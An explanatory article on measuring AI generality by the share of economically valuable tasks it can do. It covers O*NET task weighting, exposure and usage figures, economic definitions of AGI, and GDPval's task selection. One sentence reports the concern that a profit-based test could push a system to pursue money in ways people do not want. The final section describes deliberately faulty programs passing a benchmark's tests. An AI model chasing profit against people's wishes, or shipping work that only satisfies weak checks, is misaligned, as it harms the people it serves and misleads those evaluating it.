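# Economic task coverage as a measure of general AI capability

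## What economic task coverage measures

Economic task coverage is the share of economically valuable tasks that an AI system can perform to a stated standard. To measure it, an evaluator splits paid work into tasks, such as reconciling a month's accounts or drafting a lease, and works out what fraction of them the system can do. Task coverage is one way to describe how general a system is. The more usual way is to test the system's reasoning, knowledge or memory and score the answers without regard to whether anyone would pay for them.

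Economic task coverage is appealing partly because the usual tests sample only a small part of the work people do. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2026) cites a calculation that 39.7% of benchmarking effort goes to topics like mathematics and coding, while the related occupations account for 3.5% of US jobs. A system could improve greatly on such tests without becoming more useful to a nurse. A high coverage score should rule that out if the evaluator counted nursing among the tasks, but evaluators often leave it out.

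### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists were dividing jobs into tasks long before there were language models to test. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) wanted to explain why workplaces that adopted computers also tended to employ more college-educated people. They took a "machine's-eye" view of work, treating it as a series of tasks like moving an object or performing a calculation, and sorted the tasks by whether a computer of the day could do them. A task was routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, such as monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line. Driving through city traffic was nonroutine because nobody understood the rules well enough to write them down.

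Studying work by task reveals changes that job titles hide. For example, a cash machine takes over much of what a bank teller used to do, but the bank may still employ someone with that title. In US data from 1960 to 1998, computerisation was associated with less routine work and more nonroutine cognitive work within the same industries and occupations. Task changes within occupations that kept the same name accounted for almost half of the effect on demand for college-educated workers.

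Daron Acemoglu and David Autor generalised the approach in 2011 with a model that distinguishes tasks, which are units of work that produce something, from skills, which are the capabilities workers bring to those tasks. Cognitive tests of AI are meant to measure something like skill, whereas task coverage measures only whether the work gets done, so an AI system's scores on the two may differ.

Computing a share requires a list of all the tasks. For the United States, almost every researcher uses the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), a free database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. It has 1,016 occupational titles, 923 of which have data, and it lists task statements under each occupation. The list for software developers has 17 tasks, including analysing what users need and modifying existing software to fix errors.

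Most papers from 2026 use a total of 18,796 tasks. The total changes as the database is updated. O*NET's *Task Statements* file had 18,838 in the August 2026 release, and older releases had more than 19,000. Each statement belongs to exactly one occupation, so the database also includes detailed work activities, which describe work that many occupations share. O*NET's *DWA Reference* lists 2,087 of these, such as "Advise others on health and safety issues". An evaluator can therefore count tasks, activities or whole occupations, and should say which.

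A task statement is also abstract and covers many possible pieces of work. In *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) distinguish a task from an instance of it. "Write fiction or nonfiction prose" is a task in O*NET, and writing the third chapter of a particular novel is an instance. Evaluators can test only instances, and they infer from these, sometimes from one or two, whether the system can do the task.

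### The formula and a five-task economy

Give every task *i* a weight *w*, and let *p* be 1 if the system performs the task to the standard and 0 if it does not. Then:

Coverage = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Coverage is the total weight of the tasks the system performs to standard, divided by the total weight of all tasks. A five-task economy is enough to show how much this definition leaves open.

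| Task | Hours | Hourly wage | Wage bill | System performs it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 10 | $80 | $800 | Yes |
| Bookkeeping | 20 | $30 | $600 | Yes |
| Customer email | 20 | $20 | $400 | Yes |
| Bedside nursing | 30 | $40 | $1,200 | No |
| Cleaning | 20 | $15 | $300 | No |
| Total | 100 | | $3,300 | |

The same system, with the same abilities, can have different coverage depending on how the evaluator weights and selects tasks. If every task has the same weight, the system covers three out of five, or 60%. If the weights are hours, it covers 50 out of 100, or 50%. If the weights are wage bills (hours multiplied by hourly pay), it covers $1,800 out of $3,300, or 54.5%. If the evaluator counts only work that people do at a computer, the total excludes nursing and cleaning, and the system covers 100%, whatever the weights.

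The count is the least robust of these numbers because it depends on how finely the list's compilers happened to divide the work. If they had split bookkeeping into invoices, payroll and reconciliations, the system would cover five of seven tasks, or 71%, but the figures for hours and wages would not change.

Real systems also succeed on some attempts at a task and fail on others, but the formula records only 1 or 0. Suppose the system completes each of the three office tasks correctly 60% of the time. An evaluator who enters 0.6 in place of 1 gets 30% coverage by hours. One who counts a task as done when the system succeeds more than half the time gets 50%, and one who requires nine successes in ten gets zero. Published figures use more than one of these methods, and readers can easily mistake an average success rate for the share of work that could be handed over to the system.

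### Exposure, usage and adoption

Exposure is the best known of several percentages that look like coverage but measure something else. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) defined a task as exposed if access to a large language model, or to software built on one, would cut the time a person needs for it by at least half with no loss of quality. They had human annotators and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, apply this test to O*NET's descriptions of work. They estimated that a language model alone would speed up about 15% of US worker tasks this much, and that adding software built on such models would raise the share to between 47% and 56%.

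A tool can halve the time a task takes without being able to do the task itself. A tool that cuts the bookkeeper's 20 hours to 10 makes bookkeeping fully exposed, but it covers none of the bookkeeping if it cannot finish the books without the bookkeeper. Eloundou and colleagues called exposure an estimate of technical capacity and said that feasibility does not guarantee either higher productivity or automation.

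The estimates also depend a good deal on who or what does the rating. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication in which Yin and colleagues gave the same rubric to ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 and found a 3.6-fold spread in average exposure. The models disagreed most about supervisory jobs and jobs that mix thinking with physical work. If exposure were a stable property of the tasks, the ratings shouldn't vary this much between raters.

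Newer methods examine tasks in more detail. Wan and colleagues simulated workers using a chatbot, added up the time saved at each step, and estimated that current models could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 47% of occupations. This is better grounded than a judgement from a one-line description, but it is still an estimate of time saved for a person who remains in charge of the work.

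Observed usage comes from records of what people ask AI to do. In March 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a comparison showing that usage can fall far below exposure. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but usage of Claude at work covered 33%. Possible causes of the gap include legal constraints, missing software and the need for a person to verify the result. For example, authorising drug refills is rated as fully exposed, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do it.

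Anthropic confusingly calls the 33% figure "coverage". It counts a task once enough work-related Claude traffic involves it, with full weight for automated use and half weight for use in which a person works alongside the model. Nobody graded the results, so the figure can overstate what AI can do by including tasks that people tried without success. It can also understate what AI can do, because people may not have tried some tasks it could handle.

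Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) make the second point explicitly in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*. A task may turn up in chat logs because somebody was exploring, wanted help with part of it, or supervised every step, so the researchers measured usage and ability separately. On workplace scenarios for nine occupations common in their logs, the model Kimi-k2.5 usually followed the right overall workflow but made only about 60% of the required software calls correctly.

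Another way to measure coverage is to ask workers. Anthropic (2026) asked roughly 9,700 Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could already do entirely on its own. The question is close to the definition of coverage, but the answers are impressions, and they come from people who use Claude often enough to stay in the sample.

Adoption is the share of people or organisations that have started using AI. Somerstep and colleagues cite a figure of 78% of organisations reporting some use in 2024, but a firm can count if one department uses AI for one task. They also call their own index a measure of adoption, but it is closer to observed usage. In that index, only 0.4% of occupations showed AI use across at least three quarters of their tasks. Adoption can trail ability by years. In *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), which announced the GDPval benchmark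 of professional work, OpenAI noted that the internet and smartphones each took more than a decade to go from invention to widespread use. In the five-task economy, coverage by hours would be 50% on the day the system came out, while adoption would still be zero.

### Which tasks, which standard, which weights

A coverage score depends on which tasks are in the denominator, what standard counts as performing them, and how much weight each task gets. Research by the group MIT FutureTech is probably the closest to a direct measurement across the US economy, and it shows how much the score depends on the first two choices.

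Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, used GPT-4 to pick out the O*NET tasks where a language model might cut the time needed by at least 10%. From these they built 12,078 written examples of 6,648 tasks. They gave each example to five of 41 language models, and people with experience of the job rated the outputs from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would receive them. A 7 meant the output was just sufficient and usable without edits, an 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better.

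Raters judged that 60% of the outputs met the lowest of these standards, 49.7% reached the level of an average worker, and 27% were superior. The same raters judged the same outputs against each standard, so the fall from 60% to 27% comes entirely from raising the standard.

The choice of tasks matters just as much for interpreting the 60% figure. Mertens and colleagues left out purely physical work and everything else that failed the GPT-4 screen, so their figure is closer to the computer-only version of the five-task economy than to the version that includes nursing and cleaning. The figure also pools large and small models of different ages, so it isn't the coverage of any single system. These aren't faults in the study, since Mertens and colleagues state clearly that it deals with text-based tasks, but they make "AI can do 60% of tasks" a bad summary of the result.

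Weighting tasks is a more practical difficulty, because O*NET does not record how long they take. Researchers instead use its data on how relevant, important and frequent workers say each task is. Some weight tasks by importance. Eloundou and colleagues gave a weight of 1 to "core" tasks, which at least 67% of workers call relevant and which average at least 3 out of 5 for importance, and a weight of 0.5 to the rest. Neither method tracks time very well. Barbers rate both sterilising instruments and cutting hair as highly important, but they presumably spend most of the day cutting hair.

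Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to fill the gap by estimating how much time workers spend on each task. They multiplied how often workers do a task by how long one instance takes. To get the durations, they used a language model only to pick the longer task in each pair, then solved for durations that fit those rankings and add up to a normal working day. The durations are therefore inferred, but the assumptions behind them are explicit.

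The choice of task weights makes a large difference for some occupations. With core and supplemental weights, 44% of a massage therapist's tasks are exposed to language models, mostly tasks like treatment plans and client records. Weighted by estimated working time, the share is 16%. Across the economy, changing the weights changed 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations and shifted the top of the list from clerical jobs towards analytical ones. These figures measure exposure, but weights affect coverage in the same way.

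Weighting tasks by wages requires the hours spent on each task and the hourly pay for it. The official pay data that Eloundou and colleagues used are reported by occupation, not by task, so an hour of a lawyer's filing would count as much as an hour of drafting. Pay also changes over time, and a wage-weighted score will change with it even when the AI system and the work stay the same.

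## Definitions of general and transformative AI based on economic work

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but several of the best-known definitions set a threshold based on paid work. Some count a system as AGI based on the work it can do, while others require it to have changed the economy, for example by replacing workers or earning a certain profit. A system could have the ability for years before its economic effect appeared, and a narrow system could also have a large economic effect.

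### Tests of what a system can do

In 2005, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". AI programs would pass if they could do the jobs people ordinarily do. He suggested measuring progress by the fraction of these jobs that machines could do acceptably, which is a form of task coverage that counts whole jobs instead of tasks. In 2008 lecture slides, he listed both tests under the question of how we would know whether a computer is intelligent.

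Nilsson's sample of 22 job titles, quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, includes paralegal and computer programmer but also dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide. He expected some colleagues to object that AI would never do all of those jobs, and he replied, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" He pointed out that humans do all of them. However, no one person does all 22, some of which take years of training, and a person who can do three or four still counts as generally intelligent. The test therefore compares a machine with the whole workforce, which makes it much harder to pass than a comparison with one person.

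The most influential economic definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is easier to meet than Nilsson's test because "most" work is enough, but harder because the systems have to outperform people, whereas Nilsson asked only for acceptable work.

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines "transformative AI". One way for AI to qualify is to be able to do the tasks that make up the majority of the world's full-time jobs, or more than 50% of world wages, unaided and at a cost in the same range as employing people.

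Karnofsky's definition is more careful than the Charter's. It refers to the jobs of 2016, so the threshold doesn't move when the labour market changes. The cost condition also excludes work that AI can do but only at a price no employer would pay. In the five-task economy of the previous section, where people draft the contracts for $800, a system that needed $5,000 of computing to draft them would not qualify. The definition's weakness is that a system can qualify by either jobs or wages. Workers in rich countries earn a large part of the world's wages, so AI could reach 50% of wages while still being unable to do most of the world's jobs.

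### Tests of what AI has done to the economy

Karnofsky also gave a rougher definition based on AI's effect on the world, under which transformative AI is AI that precipitates a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy later published a note to stress how extreme a change it had in mind, since people often call much smaller changes transformative.

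Karnofsky thought AI that met the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, but said neither strictly implies the other. AI could also be transformative with low task coverage. His example was systems that read scientific papers, form hypotheses and design experiments, and so speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did. Such systems might be no use for dishwashing or paralegal work.

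*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of experts, defines transformative AI as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing humans in at least 50% of economically useful work. The threshold resembles the Charter's, but this definition requires that AI has actually replaced people in the labour market. It would include a collection of narrow systems that together replaced enough people, but not a system that could do half of all work if no employer had bought it.

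Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found the existing definitions ambiguous and proposed three grades of transformative AI. All three involve "practically irreversible" change, meaning change that no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo.

- **Narrowly transformative AI** changes one domain in this way, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
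- **Transformative AI** changes most important aspects of life and society, as electricity did. A key sign is a pervasive rise in economic productivity.
- **Radically transformative AI** also changes the measures of human progress and wellbeing as radically as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

Karnofsky's rough definition falls in the radical grade, so two people who both expect "transformative AI" within ten years may expect very different things.

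These grades are hard to classify as tests of ability or of effect. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define each one by AI's *potential* to cause the change, because nobody can be certain in advance what a system will do to society. That is reasonable, but it makes the grades difficult to apply. An evaluator can check whether a system keeps accounts correctly, but whether it could irreversibly change most of life also depends on its price, the law and what people decide to do with it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone do connect the radical grade to coverage, because they think it would probably come from AI that can perform the majority of economically relevant tasks, either as one human-level system or as many separate services.

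Other definitions use money directly. Mustafa Suleyman, in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper usually known as "Levels of AGI", liked the emphasis on complex, multi-step work in the real world, but objected that the test is narrower than OpenAI's definition and that aiming only for profit could encourage a system to pursue money in ways people do not want.

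### The $100 billion criterion and what replaced it

OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly used a profit figure to define AGI in a 2023 agreement. Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. The companies did not publish the agreement, but the news site The Information reported on documents describing it in December 2024.

Accounts of the report differ on whether the contract defines AGI by the systems' ability to generate profits or by their actual economic effect. Simon Willison quotes the report as saying that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* and Heise's *General artificial intelligence* instead describe profits that the systems actually generate. The Decoder adds that the systems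 also had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work.

In every version of the criterion, the $100 billion figure was based on what investors were entitled to, not on how much work AI could perform. Profit also depends on prices, costs and competition. A laboratory that gave away even a very capable model would never meet the criterion, and if profit were the only condition, a narrow product could meet it by selling well enough.

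In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to let a panel of experts decide whether AGI had been reached. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's research methods until that verification or through 2030. The panel would still need a definition of AGI.

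The arrangement lasted about six months. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported in April 2026 that the AGI clause was gone. According to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, the company's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap.

### Potential or deployment

Morris and colleagues argue that a definition of AGI should concern a system's potential, not its deployment. In their view, a system should qualify if it demonstrably performs the required tasks at the required level. Requiring AI to have already replaced a certain share of workers would make the definition depend on obstacles unrelated to the technology, such as legal, ethical and safety concerns.

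The argument is convincing if the aim is to describe the system. Suppose two countries have access to the system from the five-task economy, and one bans AI from drafting contracts. Under a replacement test, the software might count as AGI only in the country without the ban. If the other country repealed its ban, the software would become AGI there too, without any change to its code.

Morris and colleagues also apply the point to the Charter, arguing that AI has to be deployed to realise its economic value. This seems a little unfair, since the Charter's definition does not require that anyone buy the work. A system can outperform lawyers in a test that no client pays for.

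A better argument against relying on potential is that real use exposes failures that tests miss. Morris and colleagues partly accept this. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" for the quality of its pictures, but suggested that it might be only "Competent" in practice, because most people found it too hard to write prompts that got the best out of it. They therefore want benchmarks to approximate performance in use. A benchmark that includes ordinary users and awkward interfaces captures much of what deployment would show. It can still leave out legal limits and customer demand, and excluding those is the sensible part of the principle.

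Morris and colleagues' own framework has five levels of performance above "No AI", most of which compare the system with adults who have the relevant skill. A Competent system is at least at the 50th percentile, an Expert one at the 90th and an Exceptional one at the 99th, while a Superhuman one outperforms everybody. The framework is much less exact about breadth, which is what coverage measures. Morris and colleagues decline to specify what share of tasks a general system must pass, but they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%.

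Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised the framework in 2025 for treating systems as either narrow or general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they proposed five levels of generality based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered. A coverage percentage would give an even finer scale. Google researchers took a different approach in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels with a framework of cognitive abilities.

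### The Charter definition word by word

A single system can easily meet OpenAI's 11-word definition on one reading and fail it on another. In an economy with five tasks, for example, a system might draft contracts, keep the books and answer customer email but be unable to nurse or clean.

"Most" presumably means more than half, so the system passes if the evaluator counts tasks (60%) or weights them by wages (54.5%), but fails if the evaluator weights them by hours (exactly 50%). Small differences in how an evaluator interprets the other words in the definition change all three figures, as the table shows.

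| Reading | By tasks | By hours | By wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60% | 50% | 54.5% |
| Bookkeeping fails, because a bookkeeper must check the books | 40% | 30% | 36.4% |
| Email fails, because the system only equals the staff | 40% | 30% | 42.4% |
| Nursing leaves the total, because relatives do it unpaid | 75% | 71.4% | 85.7% |

**"Highly autonomous."** If a bookkeeper has to check and correct a system's accounts, the system is not doing the bookkeeping autonomously by any measure. The case is less clear when the checking is optional. For example, a law firm might insist that a partner read every contract even if the system never made a mistake. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from ability, on a scale from no AI to an agent that works alone. This allows for people giving a capable system less autonomy without making it less capable. The OpenAI Charter combines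 the two, so an evaluator has to decide whether "autonomous" describes what the system could do alone or how people actually use it.

The plural in **"systems"** may be only grammatical, but it leaves open whether one system has to do everything. If not, a contract-drafting program and a separate bookkeeping program could jointly qualify as AGI without either being general. This distinction hardly matters to someone interested in the economic effect, but it matters a great deal to someone using coverage to measure how general a system is.

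OpenAI's Charter requires AGI to "outperform humans" but does not specify which humans or by what measure. A system that drafts an equally good contract in one minute outperforms the lawyer on speed and probably on cost, but only ties on quality. Morris and colleagues read the phrase strictly and match OpenAI's threshold to their Exceptional level, the 99th percentile of skilled adults.

The MIT FutureTech ratings in the previous section illustrate how much this choice matters. If they were one system's score against the Charter, the 49.7% of outputs that at least matched an average worker would fall just short of "most", and the 27% that were better would fall far short.

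The simplest reading of **"economically valuable work"** is work that somebody pays for. On this reading, if relatives take over the nursing for free, those 30 hours drop out of the total and the system's share of the hours rises from 50% to 71.4%. The system then passes on the one measure it had failed, although its abilities have not changed and the patients need as much care as before.

A similar question is whether physical work counts. Nilsson clearly meant to include it. OpenAI's wording seems to include it too, but Morris and colleagues point out that OpenAI closed its robotics research division in 2021, which suggests to them that the company did not intend this. If only computer work counts, the five-task system scores 100%.

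### The "AGI era" dispute of September 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at a press briefing that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He suggested that people might look back on Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report by the news site The New Stack on the briefing, where someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

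This was quite different from the Charter's wording, which OpenAI had been moving away from for a while. In April, Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) noted that the company's new principles put less emphasis on AGI than the Charter had. Shortly before the launch, chief executive Sam Altman called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

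The results OpenAI published for Astra do not show whether it meets the Charter definition. EconoTimes (2026) reported that the launch announcement had no score for GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark, which covers 44 occupations. OpenAI highlighted a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract environments in which the system must work out the rules itself. The ARC Prize Foundation, the organisation behind that benchmark, recorded 62.7% with its standard setup and said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

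OpenAI did publish one result closer to office work. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and roughly 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Brockman said that Astra could get through spreadsheets and forms, often at superhuman speed. The OSWorld result is evidence about valuable work, but it doesn't measure the share of the economy's work that Astra can do. OpenAI announced an AGI era without a result from GDPval, the benchmark that comes closest to its own definition of AGI, though the missing score isn't evidence that Astra would have done badly.

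Some critics of the announcement used a different definition. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive capabilities. He expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. He may well be right, but under the Charter such failures count only if they affect work that people pay for, and Astra could fail at a large minority of that work and still meet the definition.

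Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, objected to the definition itself. She said that what counts as economically valuable depends on factors such as wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward, and asked why economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence. She also criticized the other definition OpenAI has used, in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, of systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which leaves open which humans are meant and what the systems are smarter at. A GDPval score would have helped with Brockman's claim, but it would not have addressed Johnson's objection to using economic value as the threshold.

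### Evidence of economic transformation

Definitions based on economic effects are practical because governments already collect much of the data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) includes a Transformation Tracker, which follows 12 indicators for the US economy. The lab defines transformation as explosive economic growth driven by AI, in which capital such as computers substitutes for labour so well that accumulating more capital can drive growth on its own. This definition is close to Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's radical grade.

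As of May 2026, seven of the indicators showed no evidence of transformation, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. The lab concluded that there was no decisive evidence overall.

Even the "strong" rating deserves some caution. One of the two indicators with that rating is the share of income that goes to capital rather than workers, which would approach 100% in an AI-driven explosion. The share is rising, but the lab describes this as a long-running trend, so AI cannot be the whole explanation. The share of information-processing equipment in businesses' total stock of equipment, one of the indicators with mild evidence, fell from 2000 to 2015 and has since recovered only to its early-2000s level.

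Total factor productivity is the part of output that changes in labour and capital do not explain. It is more informative about the middle grade of transformative AI, whose main sign is a broad rise in productivity. The tracker shows no break from recent productivity growth, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that technologies with many uses often raise productivity only after people have improved them and invented other things to go with them. AI could therefore pass a test of ability well before the tracker showed a rise in productivity growth.

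National totals can also hide changes that affect only some workers. In the lab's sample of payroll data, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has grown by 1.1% a year since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but among workers aged 22 to 25 in those occupations, it has shrunk by 3.8% a year. Researchers still disagree about how much of that decline AI has caused.

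## How the tasks and occupations are chosen

Nobody can test an AI system on all of the nearly 19,000 tasks in O*NET, so every coverage score depends on a sample. Evaluators can't draw examples of work at random, because there is no list of every contract people drafted or every set of accounts they closed last year. Evaluators have to commission or collect examples instead, and the rules they use determine what we can conclude about the economy from the score.

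### From GDP to 1,320 tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually explicit rules for how OpenAI chose tasks from across the US economy. OpenAI began with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. They ranged from real estate (13.8%) to information (5.4%) and together made up about 76% of GDP. Construction, transport, hotels and restaurants fell below the 5% threshold.

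They then assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in that occupation, and took the five digital occupations with the largest total wage bills in each sector. An occupation counted as digital if a language model classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital. A large wage bill can come from high pay or from a large workforce, so the list includes both lawyers and customer service representatives. Retail trade supplied only four occupations, so the total is 44 rather than 45.

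The table shows four of the nine sectors, with the annual wage bills of the largest and smallest occupations chosen.

| Sector | Share of GDP | Largest occupation chosen | Smallest occupation chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real estate | 13.8% | Property managers, $24.5 billion | Concierges, $1.8 billion |
| Professional and technical services | 8.1% | Software developers, $239.2 billion | Project management specialists, $108.8 billion |
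| Health care | 7.6% | Registered nurses, $323 billion | Medical secretaries, $37.9 billion |
| Retail trade | 6.3% | General and operations managers, $477.2 billion | Private detectives, $2.4 billion |

Taking five occupations per sector spreads the sample across industries, but it has some odd results. Concierges are included because few digital occupations are based mainly in real estate, while an occupation ranked sixth in professional services is excluded even if its total wages are fifty times those of concierges. Every occupation then gets 30 tasks, so concierges count as much as registered nurses, whose total wages are about 180 times as large.

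The sector labels are also misleading. General managers work in every industry, but GDPval puts them under retail because more of them work there than in any other sector. Patwardhan and colleagues report that the best models come close to matching experts in retail trade, but that result is partly about general managers and private detectives, and it is weak evidence about work in shops.

OpenAI recruited people from each occupation to write the tasks. Applicants needed at least four years' experience and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. OpenAI also looked for a record of promotion and management responsibility, and accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Those it recruited had 14 years' experience on average. This selection probably made the tasks better, but it also means that successful senior people decided what typical work looks like.

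Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a deliverable that the expert produced. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes several tasks. In one, the system plays a supervisor at a private investigation firm and has to write a report on an insurance claim, using two field investigators' reports and some images. In another, it answers an email about a government pension plan.

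The experts based these tasks on their own work, though OpenAI says a deliverable may be either an actual piece of work or a "similarly constructed" one. Epoch AI classifies GDPval's tasks as devised by experts and considers the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, more realistic in this respect.

The tasks then went through several rounds of review. An AI model flagged possible problems, such as a task that did not fit the occupation or that appeared to take only five minutes. A general reviewer checked that the task met the project's requirements, and a reviewer from the occupation checked that it was representative and that a colleague could complete it with the materials supplied. A third reviewer worked with the task's writer until the task was good enough. Each task received at least three human reviews, and the average was five.

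Because the check screens out very short tasks, GDPval contains hardly any of the five-minute jobs that make up much office work, such as answering a routine question or correcting an entry. Half of its tasks take an expert four hours or more.

### What the sample says about the economy

OpenAI released 220 of the 1,320 tasks, five for each occupation. Patwardhan and colleagues compared these with O*NET and found that they involved 26 of its 41 general work activities (63%), but only 208 of its 1,470 specific tasks for those occupations (14%). The 208 are about 1% of all tasks in O*NET. The percentage is much higher for general activities because an activity like "getting information" is so broad that a single example is enough to cover it. Even the 14% overstates coverage, because it counts an O*NET task as covered if a single GDPval task involves it.

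The sample is especially small for single occupations. Suppose a system succeeds on three of an occupation's five public tasks. If the five were a random sample of similar work, the 95% confidence interval for the system's true success rate would be about 15% to 95%. With 18 successes on the full set of 30, the interval would be about 41% to 77%. The tasks aren't a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger. The average over all 44 occupations is much steadier, but it covers only the occupations OpenAI picked.

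A high GDPval score is good evidence that a system can produce the kinds of documents, spreadsheets and other files that experienced people in 44 large occupations regard as typical of their work. Few other benchmarks support a claim this broad. But a score of 50% does not mean that AI can do half the work in sectors that produce three quarters of GDP, because OpenAI used the sectors only to decide where to look for occupations. People in these occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, but the tasks include only the parts of their jobs that they do at a computer.

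The description of the benchmark has since become slightly more careful. The 2025 abstract referred to "real-world economically valuable tasks", which became "knowledge-work tasks" in the version that Patwardhan and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

### Work that fits in a prompt

A benchmark task has to be self-contained, so the system can do it with the files supplied. It has to be fully specified, so graders can agree on what the system should produce. It also has to be shareable, which rules out most work involving patients' records or a company's secrets. These requirements are reasonable, but much paid work does not meet them.

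Patwardhan and colleagues left out of GDPval any tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge (what people know from experience but rarely write down), on personal data, on proprietary software or on communication between people. The system also gets only one attempt at each task, whereas a junior lawyer would show a partner a draft and revise it.

Other benchmarks have similar filters. *Towards Real-World Evaluation of Agentic Work in Freelance Marketplaces*, by Terzolo, Yi and colleagues, uses real jobs from a freelance marketplace, which should avoid the problem of experts inventing tidy tasks. But it includes only fixed-price jobs with a single milestone, and it uses an automated check to remove jobs that do not look feasible. These filters are likely to exclude long projects that change as the client sees the results.

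These filters probably raise AI scores. When Wan and colleagues simulated workers using a chatbot, they found that privacy and proprietary systems were the main obstacles to saving more time, apart from things a chatbot inherently cannot do, such as physical work. GDPval excludes tasks with either obstacle. A system could do very well on GDPval and still be of little help to an employee whose work is in company billing software that the system cannot access.

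Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of full specification by shortening GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length on average. They left out details such as where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Expert graders then judged GPT-5's work on the short prompts. The model did worse than on the full prompts and had particular trouble working out the missing context.

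Working out what to do is part of many jobs. In the five-task economy from the first section, the bookkeeper would spend some of their 20 hours finding out which invoices are in dispute and which spreadsheet is current. If an expert does this first and writes the answers into the prompt, the test covers only part of the bookkeeper's job.

The experiment is only a rough guide to the size of the effect. It used one model, GPT-5, which newer models have long since surpassed, and an early version of the public tasks, so its scores are not comparable with GDPval's main results. Patwardhan and colleagues also do not describe giving the short prompts to people. A professional who had never met the client would probably do worse with less information too, though in a real office they could ask someone, which GPT-5 could not do.

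Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, propose that benchmark designers state which work activity a task represents, under what conditions the system does it, what the work must leave for the next person, and which part of that the score measures. They tried this on a GDPval task in which the system plays a federal grant manager and has to create a tool for assessing the risks grant applicants pose.

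The task sounds like grant management, but Hua and colleagues classify the activity as design, because the system never assesses an applicant. The prompt names the relevant federal regulations without attaching them. The system has to produce the tool, and graders judge it as a document. The test does not cover whether anyone could get the tool approved, file it properly and use it in a real review. Hua and colleagues do not count this as a fault, since OpenAI never claimed to test those things, but it limits what readers can infer about managing grants from a good result.

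Hua and colleagues are more critical when a benchmark fails to check something that its own instructions require. The prompt for the grant task demands a tool that works for every type of applicant, but the public scoring criteria do not check this. Hua and colleagues found a clearer example in APEX-SWE, a benchmark of software work, where one task is to upload a file of users to online storage. They wrote three faulty programs. One uploaded made-up users, one uploaded only the first row of the file, and one scrambled the email addresses. All three passed all six tests, and one additional check would have caught all three.

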